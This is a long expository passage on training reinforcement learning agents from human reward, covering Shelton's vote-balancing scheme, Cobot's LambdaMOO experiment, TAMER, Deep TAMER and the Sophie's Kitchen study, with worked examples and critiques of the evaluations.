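Christian Shelton, a member of the Cobot team, treated combining several people's tastes as a general problem in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (Shelton, 2000). He imagines a home entertainment system that picks television programmes for whoever is in the room. Each resident can reward it by turning a dial. Adding up the dial readings would lose the information about who liked what, and would give twice the influence to anyone who turned the dial twice as far. One person's rewards can be compared with each other, but there is no common scale for comparing them with somebody else's.

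Shelton's solution is to give everyone present the same number of votes. Let αₛ(x) be the share of their votes that person s spends on situation x, and let vₛ(x, a) be the part of that share that goes to action a. The probability of action a in situation x is then

π(x, a) = Σₛ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σₛ αₛ(x),

where the sums run over the people present. A person who cares mostly about one situation can spend most of their votes there and have little say elsewhere.

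The program casts these votes on people's behalf. It tries out different policies, records how much reward each person gives under each one, and uses these records to estimate each person's ideal policy and how much each situation matters to them. It then sets each person's votes to get the best result for that person, given everyone else's votes, and repeats this until it reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, where no one would do better if only their own votes changed.

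The program has to store people's preferences and recalculate the votes whenever someone arrives or leaves. Suppose Ann wants only roll calls, while Ben wants an even mix of roll calls and silence. The program casts Ann's whole vote for roll calls and Ben's whole vote for silence, which produces the even mix Ben wants. If Ann then left and the program kept Ben's old vote, Cobot would fall silent, even though Ben still wanted roll calls half the time.

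Shelton argues that nobody could do better by "lying" about their tastes, because the program already votes as cleverly as possible on everyone's behalf. This seems too strong, because the equilibrium only ensures that a person can't gain by changing their own votes while everyone else's stay fixed. If a person gives false rewards, the program recalculates everyone else's votes too, and the new result might suit the liar better.

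In one of Shelton's simulations, an agent moves around two loops that meet at a central square. One person rewards it for completing the left loop, the other for completing the right. Shelton's program learned to pick a loop at random each time it reached the centre and then go round it quickly, so each person got what they wanted about half the time. Two simpler methods would have done much worse. If the agent had mixed the two people's ideal policies, it would have dithered near the centre, because at each step one policy would have sent it left and the other right. If it had added their rewards together, it could have circled one loop for ever, because it had no incentive to visit the other.

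It isn't clear how much of this scheme Cobot used. The Cobot papers cite Shelton for how the program learned and combined its policies, but they also describe a policy gradient method, whereas Shelton's paper describes fitting estimates by least squares. And a "mixture of the policies of the users present" sounds like the method that makes an agent dither between two loops. Dithering would probably have done Cobot less harm, since its remarks did not have to lead up to anything. If Cobot alternated between different kinds of remark, two users with different tastes could each hear some of their favourites.

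### Two dedicated trainers

*Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reports that Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative between 10 May and 10 October 2000. Users rewarded or punished 3,171 of these, about 5 per cent, or roughly one every 70 minutes. The feedback came from 254 users, most of whom tried the reward and punish verbs a few times and then lost interest. Counting each action once per user, however often the user repeated the verb, 218 of the 254 rewarded or punished 20 actions or fewer, and only 15 rewarded or punished 50 or more.

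For the great majority of users, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to uniform, with all nine actions about equally likely. Most people had given too little feedback to show a clear preference, and some may not have had one. The main exceptions were two of the most active trainers, whom the researchers called User M and User S.

| | User M | User S | Uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback events | 594 | 69 | – |
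| Favourite kind of action | Roll calls | Comments on the room | None |
| Probability of that kind | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.22 for roll calls, 0.11 for comments |
| Entropy of the policy | 0.03 | 1.93 | 2.2 |

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. If pₐ is the probability of action a, the entropy is −Σ pₐ ln pₐ, which is zero when the agent always does the same thing and ln 9, or 2.2, when all nine actions are equally likely. M's policy had an entropy of 0.03, so Cobot almost always chose the same action for M. It had settled on one of the two kinds of roll call, since an even split between them would have given an entropy of at least 0.69. S's policy was much closer to uniform, with about the same entropy as an even choice among seven actions. This suggests that Cobot had learned that S liked comments on the room but had found little reason to prefer any one of the other eight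 actions.

M's training shifted Cobot's choices strongly towards roll calls when M was in the Living Room, and the choices became more even again when M left. Cobot's behaviour also shifted towards S's preferences when S was there. How far one person could shift it presumably depended on who else was there. If Cobot had mixed everyone's policies equally, the probability of a roll call in a room with M and nine people whose policies were still uniform would have been about 0.30, compared with 0.22 without M.

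Neither M's taste nor S's depended much on what else was happening in the room. To find users whose tastes did, the researchers treated the weights for each feature as a vector with nine components, one for each action, and measured the angle between it and the vector of bias weights, which represent the user's general taste. A large angle means that the feature changes which actions the user prefers.

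User O seemed to dislike roll calls when there had already been several or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. The two relevant features were at about 40 degrees to O's bias. User C had different preferences when everyone was making one roll call after another. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone but acted even more often than it did elsewhere, and trained it to behave differently there than in the Living Room. The researchers also suggested that User B tended to ignore Cobot when many friends were present, but the angle for that feature was only about 10 degrees.

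These findings are weak evidence because the researchers looked through many features for each of their top users and reported the ones that stood out, without testing how often an angle of that size would appear by chance. The findings do make sense as descriptions of people, and the researchers said they matched their own observations of the users. O's case is the most convincing because a dislike of stale jokes is so common.

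### Why the praise dried up

In most reinforcement learning experiments, a rising average reward shows that the agent is learning, but Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. The researchers also measured the total amount of feedback, counting punishments as positive numbers instead of subtracting them. This total would have stayed about the same if users had only switched from praising Cobot to punishing it. It fell too, so users were giving less feedback overall.

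One of the two explanations Isbell and colleagues give is that users' tastes changed. New features were popular in LambdaMOO but could later become irritating, as the researchers had seen with many other objects there. A user might reward Cobot's first few roll calls but be tired of them by the fiftieth, and by then Cobot would have learned a preference the user no longer had.

The other explanation is that once Cobot was mostly doing what users wanted, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake. The main evidence comes from M and S. Cobot had learned their tastes and acted on them, but both gave feedback less often over time. Unlike a programmed reward, human feedback can taper off once a behavior has been learned, as when an owner stops praising a trained dog every time it sits.

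Cobot should carry on as before for a satisfied user and try something new for a bored one, but it receives no feedback from either. M may have stopped rewarding roll calls out of contentment or because roll calls were no longer funny, and the reward record alone doesn't show which.

M may also just have visited less often. According to the caption of the researchers' graph of average reward, the horizontal axis counts only the actions that received feedback. There were 3,171 of these, but the axis runs to about 60,000, so it must count all of Cobot's actions. If M's average included actions that Cobot took while M was away, it would have fallen whenever M spent less time in the Living Room, even if M treated Cobot the same way. A separate average for the times when M was present would have removed this doubt.

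Silence from satisfied users is a problem for learning as well as for measuring the results. If a program records silence as a reward of zero, the average reward for M's favourite action will sink towards the averages for the others, only because M has stopped praising it. The program may then drift away from the behaviour M liked, until M notices and starts training it again. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) presented experiments in which people's feedback depended on what the agent was already doing, which fits the idea that praise fades once good behaviour becomes normal. Feedback also declined when people trained a Tetris-playing program, so the problem was not unique to LambdaMOO.

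Some kinds of boredom were easier to handle. Cobot could learn that O disliked repeats, because it had features for whether it had used a roll call before and whether there had been other roll calls recently. It had no feature for how many months a user had been listening to roll calls.

### Did the training succeed?

Isbell and colleagues won a best paper award at a 2001 conference for an early report on this work. In 2006 they described Cobot as perhaps the first successful use of reinforcement learning in such a complex online social environment. Average reward had turned out to be a poor measure, so they instead checked whether the policy Cobot learned for a user matched the rewards the user had given, and whether its behaviour moved towards that policy when the user was in the room.

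Cobot did well on both comparisons, but they are fairly easy tests. The program computed M's policy from M's rewards, so a match between them mainly shows that the learning algorithm worked. That was worth checking, because feedback was scarce and some of it was about the wrong action. The researchers ranked the nine actions by reward and by probability, treated nearly equal values as ties, and counted the disagreements. They found almost perfect agreement for M. But M's policy gave eight of the nine actions a probability close to zero, and if those counted as ties, few disagreements were possible. The second comparison mostly confirms that Cobot was mixing in the policies of the people present, as its designers had programmed it to.

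Neither test shows that people enjoyed Cobot more because it had learned, since the researchers had no control group with a version that did not learn. Cobot was already the most popular occupant of the Living Room before it could learn, and the researchers left all its old functions running throughout the experiment because they thought people might not accept it without them. Users who were fond of Cobot in October may have liked its statistics and strange conversation, with or without the roll calls.

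The experiment also can't be repeated exactly. Isbell and colleagues listed this among the difficulties from the start, since the participants were a worldwide community of volunteers with their own friendships, feuds and running jokes. A second Cobot in the same room would also have interacted with people who already knew the first.

A control would still have been possible within the original five months. On randomly chosen days, Cobot could have ignored what it had learned and picked each action with equal probability, without telling anyone. If the learning mattered to users, they should have punished or silenced Cobot more often on those days. M would surely have noticed the missing roll calls, and S might have noticed fewer comments. Most other users would have seen little difference, since the policies Cobot had learned for them were already close to random.

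## How does TAMER turn a trainer's approval into behaviour?

Cobot's designers passed its users' rewards to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as if a formula had computed them. Brad Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin thought this wasted much of what a trainer knows. A trainer who punishes a move has usually considered what it will lead to, so the agent doesn't have to work that out again. It can learn to predict how the trainer would judge each possible action, and take the action it expects the trainer to rate highest. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, tried this on Tetris. Their framework's name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement.

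### Learning to predict the trainer

Predicting a trainer's reward is a problem in *supervised learning*, in which a program learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. A spam filter, for example, learns from messages that people have marked as spam. In TAMER, each example is an action in a particular state, and its label is the human reward it received. Knox and Stone write the resulting reward model as Ĥ(s, a), the predicted reward for action a in state s. The agent's policy is to take the action with the highest Ĥ.

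A TAMER agent is myopic. Its discount factor is 0, so it ignores future reward. With that setting, the robot on Sutton and Barto's grid would not learn to walk to square A, because the steps towards it earned nothing. But a trainer who knew about square A would praise those steps, and the robot would then take them without looking ahead. Knox's dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, later compared agents with different discount factors. Knox and Stone also built a far-sighted variant called VI-TAMER.

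The predictions can be quite inaccurate as long as they rank the actions correctly. If a trainer would give +2 for one move and +1 for another, a model that predicts 0.3 and 0.1 produces the same behaviour as a perfect one. This matters because a person gives so few rewards that the predictions may never get close to the true numbers.

The model has to predict rewards for actions, not just for states. Knox and colleagues tried a version that predicted reward from the state alone, and it did not learn appreciably. To teach such an agent, a trainer would have to get the model to rank thousands of states correctly. When the model predicts rewards for actions, she only has to get it to rank the best action first in each state.

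Because the agent has no programmed reward, the trainer alone decides what counts as good play. She could teach a Tetris agent to build the tallest possible tower, provided the model can represent that preference.

### One punished move in Tetris

In Tetris, pieces made of four blocks fall one at a time into a grid, here 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the pile passes the top. A subroutine lists all the places where the falling piece could come to rest, and Knox and Stone's agent picks one instead of steering the piece as it falls.

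The program describes the board with 22 features. They include the heights of the ten columns, the height of the tallest column, the nine differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). An action's features f are the changes it makes to these 22 numbers. The predicted reward is a weighted sum, w·f, with one weight for each feature. At every step the program goes through the same loop:

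1. Read the human reward h that the trainer has given since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, compare it with the prediction for the action it refers to and correct the weights.
3. Compute the features and the predicted reward of every action now available.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction.

The correction in the second step is

w ← w + α(h − w·f)f.

The bracketed term is the error, the difference between the reward the trainer gave and the one the model predicted. The step size α sets how much of that error each update corrects.

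Suppose that the first three columns are 2, 1 and 1 blocks high, the rest of the board is empty, and all the weights are zero. A two-by-two piece arrives. The agent drops it on the first two columns, where it rests on the taller one and leaves a hole in the second. The trainer presses the "bad" key once, so h is −1. With α = 0.01, the weights change as follows.

| Feature | Change caused by the move | New weight |
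|---|---|---|
| Height of column 1 | +2 | −0.02 |
| Height of column 2 | +3 | −0.03 |
| Height of tallest column | +2 | −0.02 |
| Difference between columns 1 and 2 | −1 | +0.01 |
| Difference between columns 2 and 3 | +3 | −0.03 |
| Number of holes | +1 | −0.01 |

The model now predicts −0.28 for the same move on the same board. Placing the square on columns 2 and 3, which leaves no hole, gets −0.08, because this also raises column 2 and the tallest column. Placing it on the empty floor at the far right gets 0, so the agent would try that next.

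Any move that leaves a hole anywhere on the board now loses 0.01 for it. The penalty is small because the program has no way to identify the hole as the reason for the punishment, so it divides the punishment among everything that changed. This has also introduced an error, since the positive weight in the table slightly favours making the first two columns uneven. Further training should correct this. If the trainer also punishes holes in other columns, the weight for holes will fall each time, while the adjustments to column weights will be spread across different columns.

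In Tetris, a trainer judges each placement while the next piece is falling. By then the agent has already chosen where that piece will go, so it can repeat a mistake once before the punishment takes effect.

### What the agent does when the trainer is silent

The program skips the correction when h is zero. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer might not be paying attention, or might have stopped because she was satisfied. The agent's weights don't change while she is silent, so she can walk away and the agent will keep playing the same way.

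The disadvantage is that a trainer can't express mild disapproval by staying silent, as she can in clicker training. In TAMER, a clumsy action keeps its old high score when she withholds praise. To raise her standards, she has to punish that action or praise a better one if the agent happens to do it.

Reinforcement learning agents usually try a random action now and then, in case it turns out better than the ones they know. Knox and Stone's agents never did this, but they still explored, because punishment lowered an action's score until another action scored highest, so the trainer was in effect directing the search. Knox and Stone advised their Tetris trainers that if the agent wasn't doing something they wanted, they could punish it more and praise it less until it did, and then reward it heavily.

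This works only if the trainer knows that something better is possible. If she praises a mediocre move because she has never thought of a better one, the mediocre move's score goes up and the agent keeps choosing it. Knox and Stone recommended adding some non-greedy choices for tasks with actions that the trainer doesn't know about or can't evaluate.

### Which action was the reward for?

Tetris is slow enough for a trainer to judge each move separately. In *Mountain Car*, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a trainer to judge each action.

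Knox and Stone's solution was to divide the credit among recent actions according to how long people take to respond. Let p(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds between an action and the trainer's key press. If a step started t seconds before the press and ended t′ seconds before it, its credit is

c = ∫ p(x) dx, taken from t′ to t.

This is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step, on the assumption that each press refers to a single action.

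For Mountain Car, TAMER assigned credit on the assumption that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, and never outside that range. Suppose the trainer presses a key just as a step ends. That step began only 0.15 seconds ago, too recently for her to have reacted to it, so it gets a credit of 0. The step before it took place between 0.15 and 0.30 seconds ago. Only 0.10 seconds of it falls inside the 0.4-second range, so it gets 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. The two steps before that fall entirely inside the range and get 0.15/0.40 each, or 0.375, which brings the total to 1.

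The program then multiplies each step's features by its credit, adds the results, and uses the sum as the features of a single action in the usual update. If the car accelerated left during the two older steps and right during the two newer ones, accelerating left gets three quarters of the credit. This is reasonable if the trainer took half a second to respond to the car accelerating left. If she reacted quickly and was punishing the switch to the right, most of the blame goes to the wrong action, and later feedback has to correct it.

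Knox and colleagues took their estimates of delay from psychology, using a 1984 study by William Hockley that timed people as they searched a display and pressed a button to report their decision. Few people answered very quickly, most took a little longer, and some took much longer. A gamma distribution has this shape, and Knox and colleagues first proposed using one to assign credit. They also suggested measuring each trainer's reaction time and adjusting the curve to fit.

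None of these curves assigns credit to actions the agent hasn't taken yet. Knox and Stone therefore told Mountain Car trainers not to reward or punish anything before it happened, even if they could see it coming.

### Three games of Tetris

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five of them well versed in AI and four with no background in computer science. They knew nothing about the agent's features or how it learned. By the third game, the average agent cleared 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that had learned without a trainer:

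| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER's speed advantage is real, but the table slightly exaggerates it. The "about 0" for policy iteration is misleading because the method started from weights its designers had set by hand, which according to Knox and Stone already cleared about 30 lines per game. Another version of the relational learner had reached about 42 lines by its third game, but its designers rejected it because it had forgotten how to play by the fifth. TAMER's count also leaves out the trainers' practice. Each person had trained two other agents before the one whose scores Knox and Stone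 reported, so that agent started from scratch but with an experienced trainer.

The table also shows how low TAMER's peak performance was, since the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and they told the researchers that they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. Their silence is therefore easier to interpret than that of Cobot's users, because it didn't simply mean that they had become content with the agent's play.

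Knox and Stone offered two explanations for the ceiling, both concerning the learning method, but tested neither. Some of the programs that cleared hundreds of thousands of lines also used a weighted sum of board features, so such a model can represent excellent play. But those programs searched directly for weights that gave high scores, whereas TAMER fits its weights to the trainer's rewards, and the best weights for predicting how many times she will press a key may not be the best for ranking moves. TAMER's step size is also fixed, so the last few rewards can shift the weights even late in training. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning that makes the same kind of small, repeated corrections, reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games when Knox and Stone ran it. A third possibility is that the trainers had taught the agent everything they knew about Tetris that two keys could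 convey.

### Nineteen trainers on Mountain Car

The comparison on Mountain Car was more controlled, because Knox and Stone ran the competing programs themselves. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, and the first agent counted as practice. The programmed reward was −1 for every step before the car reached the goal. The researchers used this reward to score the TAMER agents but never gave it to them.

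Knox and Stone compared TAMER with two Sarsa agents that learned from the programmed reward, using the same kind of features and weighted sum. They tuned one for the highest total reward over 3 episodes and the other for the highest total over 20. Turning a Sarsa program like these into TAMER takes only a few changes, which they list on a web page accompanying the paper. The main ones are setting γ to 0, replacing the programmed reward with the trainer's, ignoring rewards of zero, and always taking the top-scoring action.

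Throughout the experiment, the TAMER agents did better on average than the Sarsa agent tuned for 3 episodes. They also beat the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, after which the two were about level. Agents with the best five trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those with the worst five did somewhat worse than the one tuned for 20. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. The researchers chose the best and worst trainers after seeing their results, so luck accounts for some of the gap, but the agents all ran the same program and their performance still depended noticeably on the trainer.

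The episode counts leave out help that both the Sarsa and TAMER agents received. To tune the Sarsa agents, Knox and Stone changed one setting at a time over fifty or more rounds of testing, which would have been impossible with a real car that could crash. Trainers with a background in AI had written instructions to first drive the car themselves until they knew what a nearly perfect run looked like. The instructions also warned that one of the biggest dangers to the results was a trainer deciding that the agent was "good enough" when it could be much better. TAMER learns quickly because the trainer has already learned the task, so it saves time only on tasks that someone already knows how to do.

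### Adding a programmed reward

Ignoring the programmed reward makes sense when nobody can write one, but it wastes information when somebody can. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, called human reward "rich yet flawed" and programmed reward "poor yet flawless". Trainers can evaluate a move at once by pressing a key, but they get bored and make mistakes. A programmed reward for winning a game is accurate but may come only at the end. It is flawless only by definition, because it specifies what the agent should maximise. If the designer has written the wrong formula, the agent will pursue the wrong goal.

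They took two reward models that people had already trained on Mountain Car, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of the nineteen. They then let a Sarsa agent learn from the programmed reward for 500 episodes, with help from one of these models. The question was where in the program the help should go in. They tried eight places, and four of them worked well:

- **Reward shaping** adds the predicted human reward to the programmed reward.
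- **Q augmentation** adds it to the agent's estimate of each action's long-term value, Q, both when choosing actions and when updating the estimates.
- **Action biasing** adds it to Q only when the agent chooses an action.
- **Control sharing** sometimes lets the TAMER agent choose the action outright.

In action biasing, the agent takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a),

where β is the weight given to the trainer. The program multiplied β by 0.98 after each episode, so the trainer's influence halved about every 34 episodes and had practically vanished by the end. The agent began by doing more or less what the trainer would have praised, and gradually came to rely on its own experience.

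Action biasing did best overall. Agents that used one of the successful methods often ended up performing better than either TAMER or Sarsa alone. Almost all of those that finished ahead of Sarsa stayed ahead when the researchers gave Sarsa twice as many episodes. The trainer had apparently led them to good policies that Sarsa was slow to find, or might never have found.

The agent's performance depended on its starting estimates of each action's value. Sarsa alone did best when every estimate started at 0. This is optimistic in a task where every step earns a reward of −1, and it encourages the agent to try everything, because the estimate for an action falls only after the agent tries it. When Sarsa was combined with a trainer's advice, this optimism worked against the advice. The agent tried the trainer's favourite actions first, so their estimates fell first, and the actions she disliked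 looked better by comparison. Starting every estimate at about −120, which is worse than a good policy achieves, avoided this problem.

In one failed attempt, Knox and Stone used the reward model to build the kind of bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell had proved safe. They set each state's potential to the highest reward the model predicted for any action there. This had very little effect. This kind of bonus rewards the agent for moving from worse states to better ones, but a trainer may praise the best available move just as warmly in a bad position as in a good one. Her rewards rank the actions within a state but reveal little about which states are desirable. Knox and Stone noted, though, that the trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which had no use for that information.

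The 2010 results also somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Most of the methods had an adjustable setting such as β, and Knox and Stone tried four to six values and reported the best. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) reported results across a range of values for the four successful methods and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing did best in both tasks and were less sensitive to the setting. In the pole-balancing task, reward shaping made no significant difference even at its best value.

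This ranking casts doubt on the most common proposal, adding human reward to programmed reward, which is how Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen agent worked. Knox and Stone concluded that methods did better the more directly they influenced which actions the agent tried, and worse the more they interfered with its estimates of value. If a trainer's praise is added to the reward, the agent learns inflated values for the actions she likes and has to unlearn them as her influence fades. Praise that only affects which actions the agent tries doesn't distort the values it learns.

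The 2012 paper also let a trainer step in while the agent was learning. The program recorded where in the task she had recently given training, because a single β that shrinks over time would not work if she arrived late or taught only part of the task. Her influence was strong in similar situations and weak elsewhere, and it faded when she stopped. Agents with this help did better than Sarsa alone in both tasks. In three of four comparisons, it was better for the trainer to build on what the agent had already learned than to start again, and the fourth was about even. But one author did all the training, and three runs per condition were too few to show statistical significance.

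### Deep TAMER

All these agents depended on a short list of hand-picked features. The Tetris agent used 22, and the Mountain Car agent used the car's position and speed. According to MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement*, the robot Nexi, which Knox trained with TAMER, used the distance and angle of a special marker to decide whether to turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. A weighted sum of raw pixels would be useless for most tasks, because a single pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours.

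*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and trained it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. The agent saw the two most recent screens, a total of 51,200 numbers. A person can't press a key often enough in fifteen minutes to train a large network on inputs of that size, so the researchers reduced how much the network had to learn from the trainer.

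Before any trainer gave feedback, the researchers trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, on screens from a player that moved at random. It compressed each screen to 100 numbers. They then kept the compressing part unchanged and used human feedback to train only a small network on top of it, which predicted a reward for each of the four possible actions.

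Deep TAMER also used each feedback signal many times, whereas the original TAMER agent made one update for each signal and then discarded it. Deep TAMER stored every signal, typically about 1,000 in a session, with the actions it might have referred to. It updated its network every 10 steps using stored signals drawn at random, while new signals arrived only about every 25 steps. Each new signal also caused an immediate update, so the trainer could see it take effect.

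Deep TAMER also changed how the agent divided a reward among recent actions. In the original TAMER, the credit-weighted sum of the predictions had to match the reward. If two actions shared the credit equally for a reward of 1, predictions of 2 and 0 would fit perfectly. Deep TAMER adjusts each action's prediction towards 1 separately, giving more weight to actions with more credit. Warnell and colleagues thought this better reflected what trainers mean, since a person who presses "good" is usually judging a particular action rather than a total.

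Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for fifteen. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and after fifteen they passed the score of a professional game tester. Six of the nine finished with an agent that played better than they did. In another test, nine trainers used the original TAMER on the same screens and produced no useful policy. Two standard deep reinforcement learning programs also failed, whether they trained for the same fifteen minutes or for their usual 50 to 100 million steps.

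So a trainer's own skill does not limit what she can teach. Someone who can't reliably knock down ten pins can still see when the agent has done it. But Warnell and colleagues tested only one game, which they chose because it was hard for other programs. Each trainer also played it only twice, which is a rough measure of how well they could have played with practice.

The researchers also ran a smaller comparison of ways to account for the trainer's delay. The gamma distribution from the earlier TAMER work, which gives only about 1 per cent of the credit to actions more than two seconds old, did worse than a uniform distribution reaching back four seconds, which gives such actions about half of the credit. This is probably because the trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so they usually responded between two and four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Hockley's reaction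 times measured how fast people can respond to what they see, and did not include this kind of waiting.

This is a problem for Knox and Stone's central assumption in TAMER, that a trainer judges an action as soon as it happens, by its expected consequences. In Bowling, people apparently preferred to wait for the consequences. The agent then had to work out which of the roughly 80 actions in the last four seconds had earned the reward, a small version of the credit assignment problem that human reward was supposed to remove. It managed this because the wait was short. If trainers had to wait a minute for the result, neither distribution would give any credit to the action responsible.

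Warnell and colleagues contrasted Deep TAMER with the 2017 experiments at OpenAI and DeepMind, in which people compared pairs of video clips. The agent in those experiments had to take about 10 million steps in a simulator while people gave feedback, whereas Deep TAMER learned in real time and could run on an ordinary laptop. But it needed a simulator beforehand to collect screens for the autoencoder, so a robot would first have to gather images another way.

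Deep TAMER is now a standard comparison for other methods of live training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it and TAMER as methods that replace the task's reward, unlike COACH, in which feedback adjusts the policy more directly. The original Deep TAMER can't control a steering wheel or a robot's joint, because it has to compare the predicted reward of every action, and these can turn to any angle within their range. *CREW* (2024) got around this by training a second network to output the action with the highest predicted reward. Fifty people then spent about half an hour each training agents on three tasks, in what the paper describes as the largest study of live human training so far. *GUIDE* (2024) used a similar version as its baseline, and let trainers give a continuous signal instead of separate key presses. While a person trained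 the agent, the program also trained a network to imitate that person's feedback.

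## How do people use a reward button?

Knox and Stone told their Mountain Car trainers not to reward or punish anything before it happened. An earlier experiment at the MIT Media Lab suggests why this instruction was needed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake, and examined what the trainers were trying to communicate. The trainers used reward to evaluate what Sophie had just done, but also to indicate what it should do next, and perhaps to encourage it. Most earlier projects had assumed that people would use reward only to evaluate past actions, which is how a learning algorithm treats it.

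### Teaching Sophie to bake

In the computer game Sophie's Kitchen, Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Five objects start on the shelf: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray. Sophie can turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use it on another object, but can hold only one thing at a time. To bake a cake, she must put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, put the batter in the tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), lists one way to do this in 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with between two and seven actions available in each. Disasters, such as putting the eggs in the oven, give a reward of −1 and end the attempt. The program also subtracts 0.04 for each step short of the goal, to encourage short recipes.

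The trainer controlled a vertical bar with the mouse. Dragging up made it green, for praise, and dragging down made it red, for blame. When she released the mouse button, the program, called Sophie, received a number between −1 and 1. The trainer could also click on an object to make the reward about that object, which the instructions described as telling Sophie, "this is what I'm talking about". The learning algorithm ignored the choice of object. The researchers recorded it only to find out what people would try to communicate.

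Sophie learns by Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.75. After an action a takes it from state s to state s′, with reward r, the program makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3[r + 0.75 max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose all values start at zero and the trainer gives +1 when Sophie picks up the bowl. Leaving aside the small charge per step, the value of that action rises to 0.3. The next time Sophie takes an action that leads to the same situation, that earlier action gains 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, even if the trainer stays silent. Value spreads backwards in this way, but it shrinks quickly. From the first of 28 actions, a reward of 1 for the last is worth only 0.75²⁷, or about 0.0004, so Sophie depends heavily on praise along the way.

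The participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they were not all beginners. They trained Sophie for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then make alone. Only one person failed to teach the task. A software error interrupted four sessions on the first day, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

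### Praise for the next step

If object rewards were feedback on past actions, they should have been about the last object Sophie used. For 8 of the 18 trainers, fewer than half of the object rewards were about that object. This doesn't prove that these trainers were looking ahead, since a slow trainer might have been giving feedback on an object from two actions earlier.

The researchers therefore looked for rewards that were unlikely to be for a past action. The bowl and the tray start on the shelf, empty, and no sensible recipe involves putting them back empty. A trainer who rewards the empty bowl while Sophie is facing the shelf almost certainly means "pick this up". Fifteen of the 18 people gave rewards of this kind, and for more than half of the group they made up a substantial share of all rewards to the bowl and tray. In interviews, many participants confirmed that they had used,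 or tried to use, object rewards to point out what Sophie should use next.

The algorithm credited this praise to the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf, and the trainer praises the bowl to suggest it as the next object. The program raises the value of putting down the eggs, not of picking up the bowl. If Sophie then picks up the spoon, the trainer may conclude that praise doesn't work.

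The interface probably encouraged people to give guidance. They could point at objects, were told that Sophie would know what they were talking about, and had no other way to make a suggestion. With only a "good" key and a "bad" key, they would have had fewer chances to recommend a bowl. The experiment shows that people will use rewards to direct an agent when the interface lets them, but it doesn't show how often they would do so with a simpler device.

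Trainers can also object to an action before it happens. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the examples of a child and a dog scolded for what they seem about to do. The paper describes a version of TAMER for the robot Nexi that accepts feedback on intended actions as well as past ones. The robot can then learn to avoid a catastrophe without first causing one. Knox and Stone's earlier instruction had prevented misplaced credit in Mountain Car, but it also ruled out such warnings.

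### A separate button for guidance

Thomaz's first modification added a separate signal for guidance. The trainer could right-click on an object to draw a yellow square around it, and Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action to give the trainer time to do so. If a square appeared, Sophie chose at random among the actions involving that object. Otherwise it chose as before. The square affected only the choice of action, while praise and blame continued to change the values. Knox and Stone's action biasing later relied on a similar separation between choosing actions and changing values.

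Thomaz first trained 20 agents herself, ten with guidance and ten without, on a simplified task that left out stirring, among other things. She then compared two groups of ordinary players, about 28 people in all.

| Average per agent | Thomaz, no guidance | Thomaz, guidance | Players, no guidance | Players, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
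| Actions needed | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816.4 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |

Guidance more than halved the number of actions that ordinary players needed. It also raised the share of time that Sophie spent in states on an efficient recipe from 60.3 per cent to 72.4 per cent.

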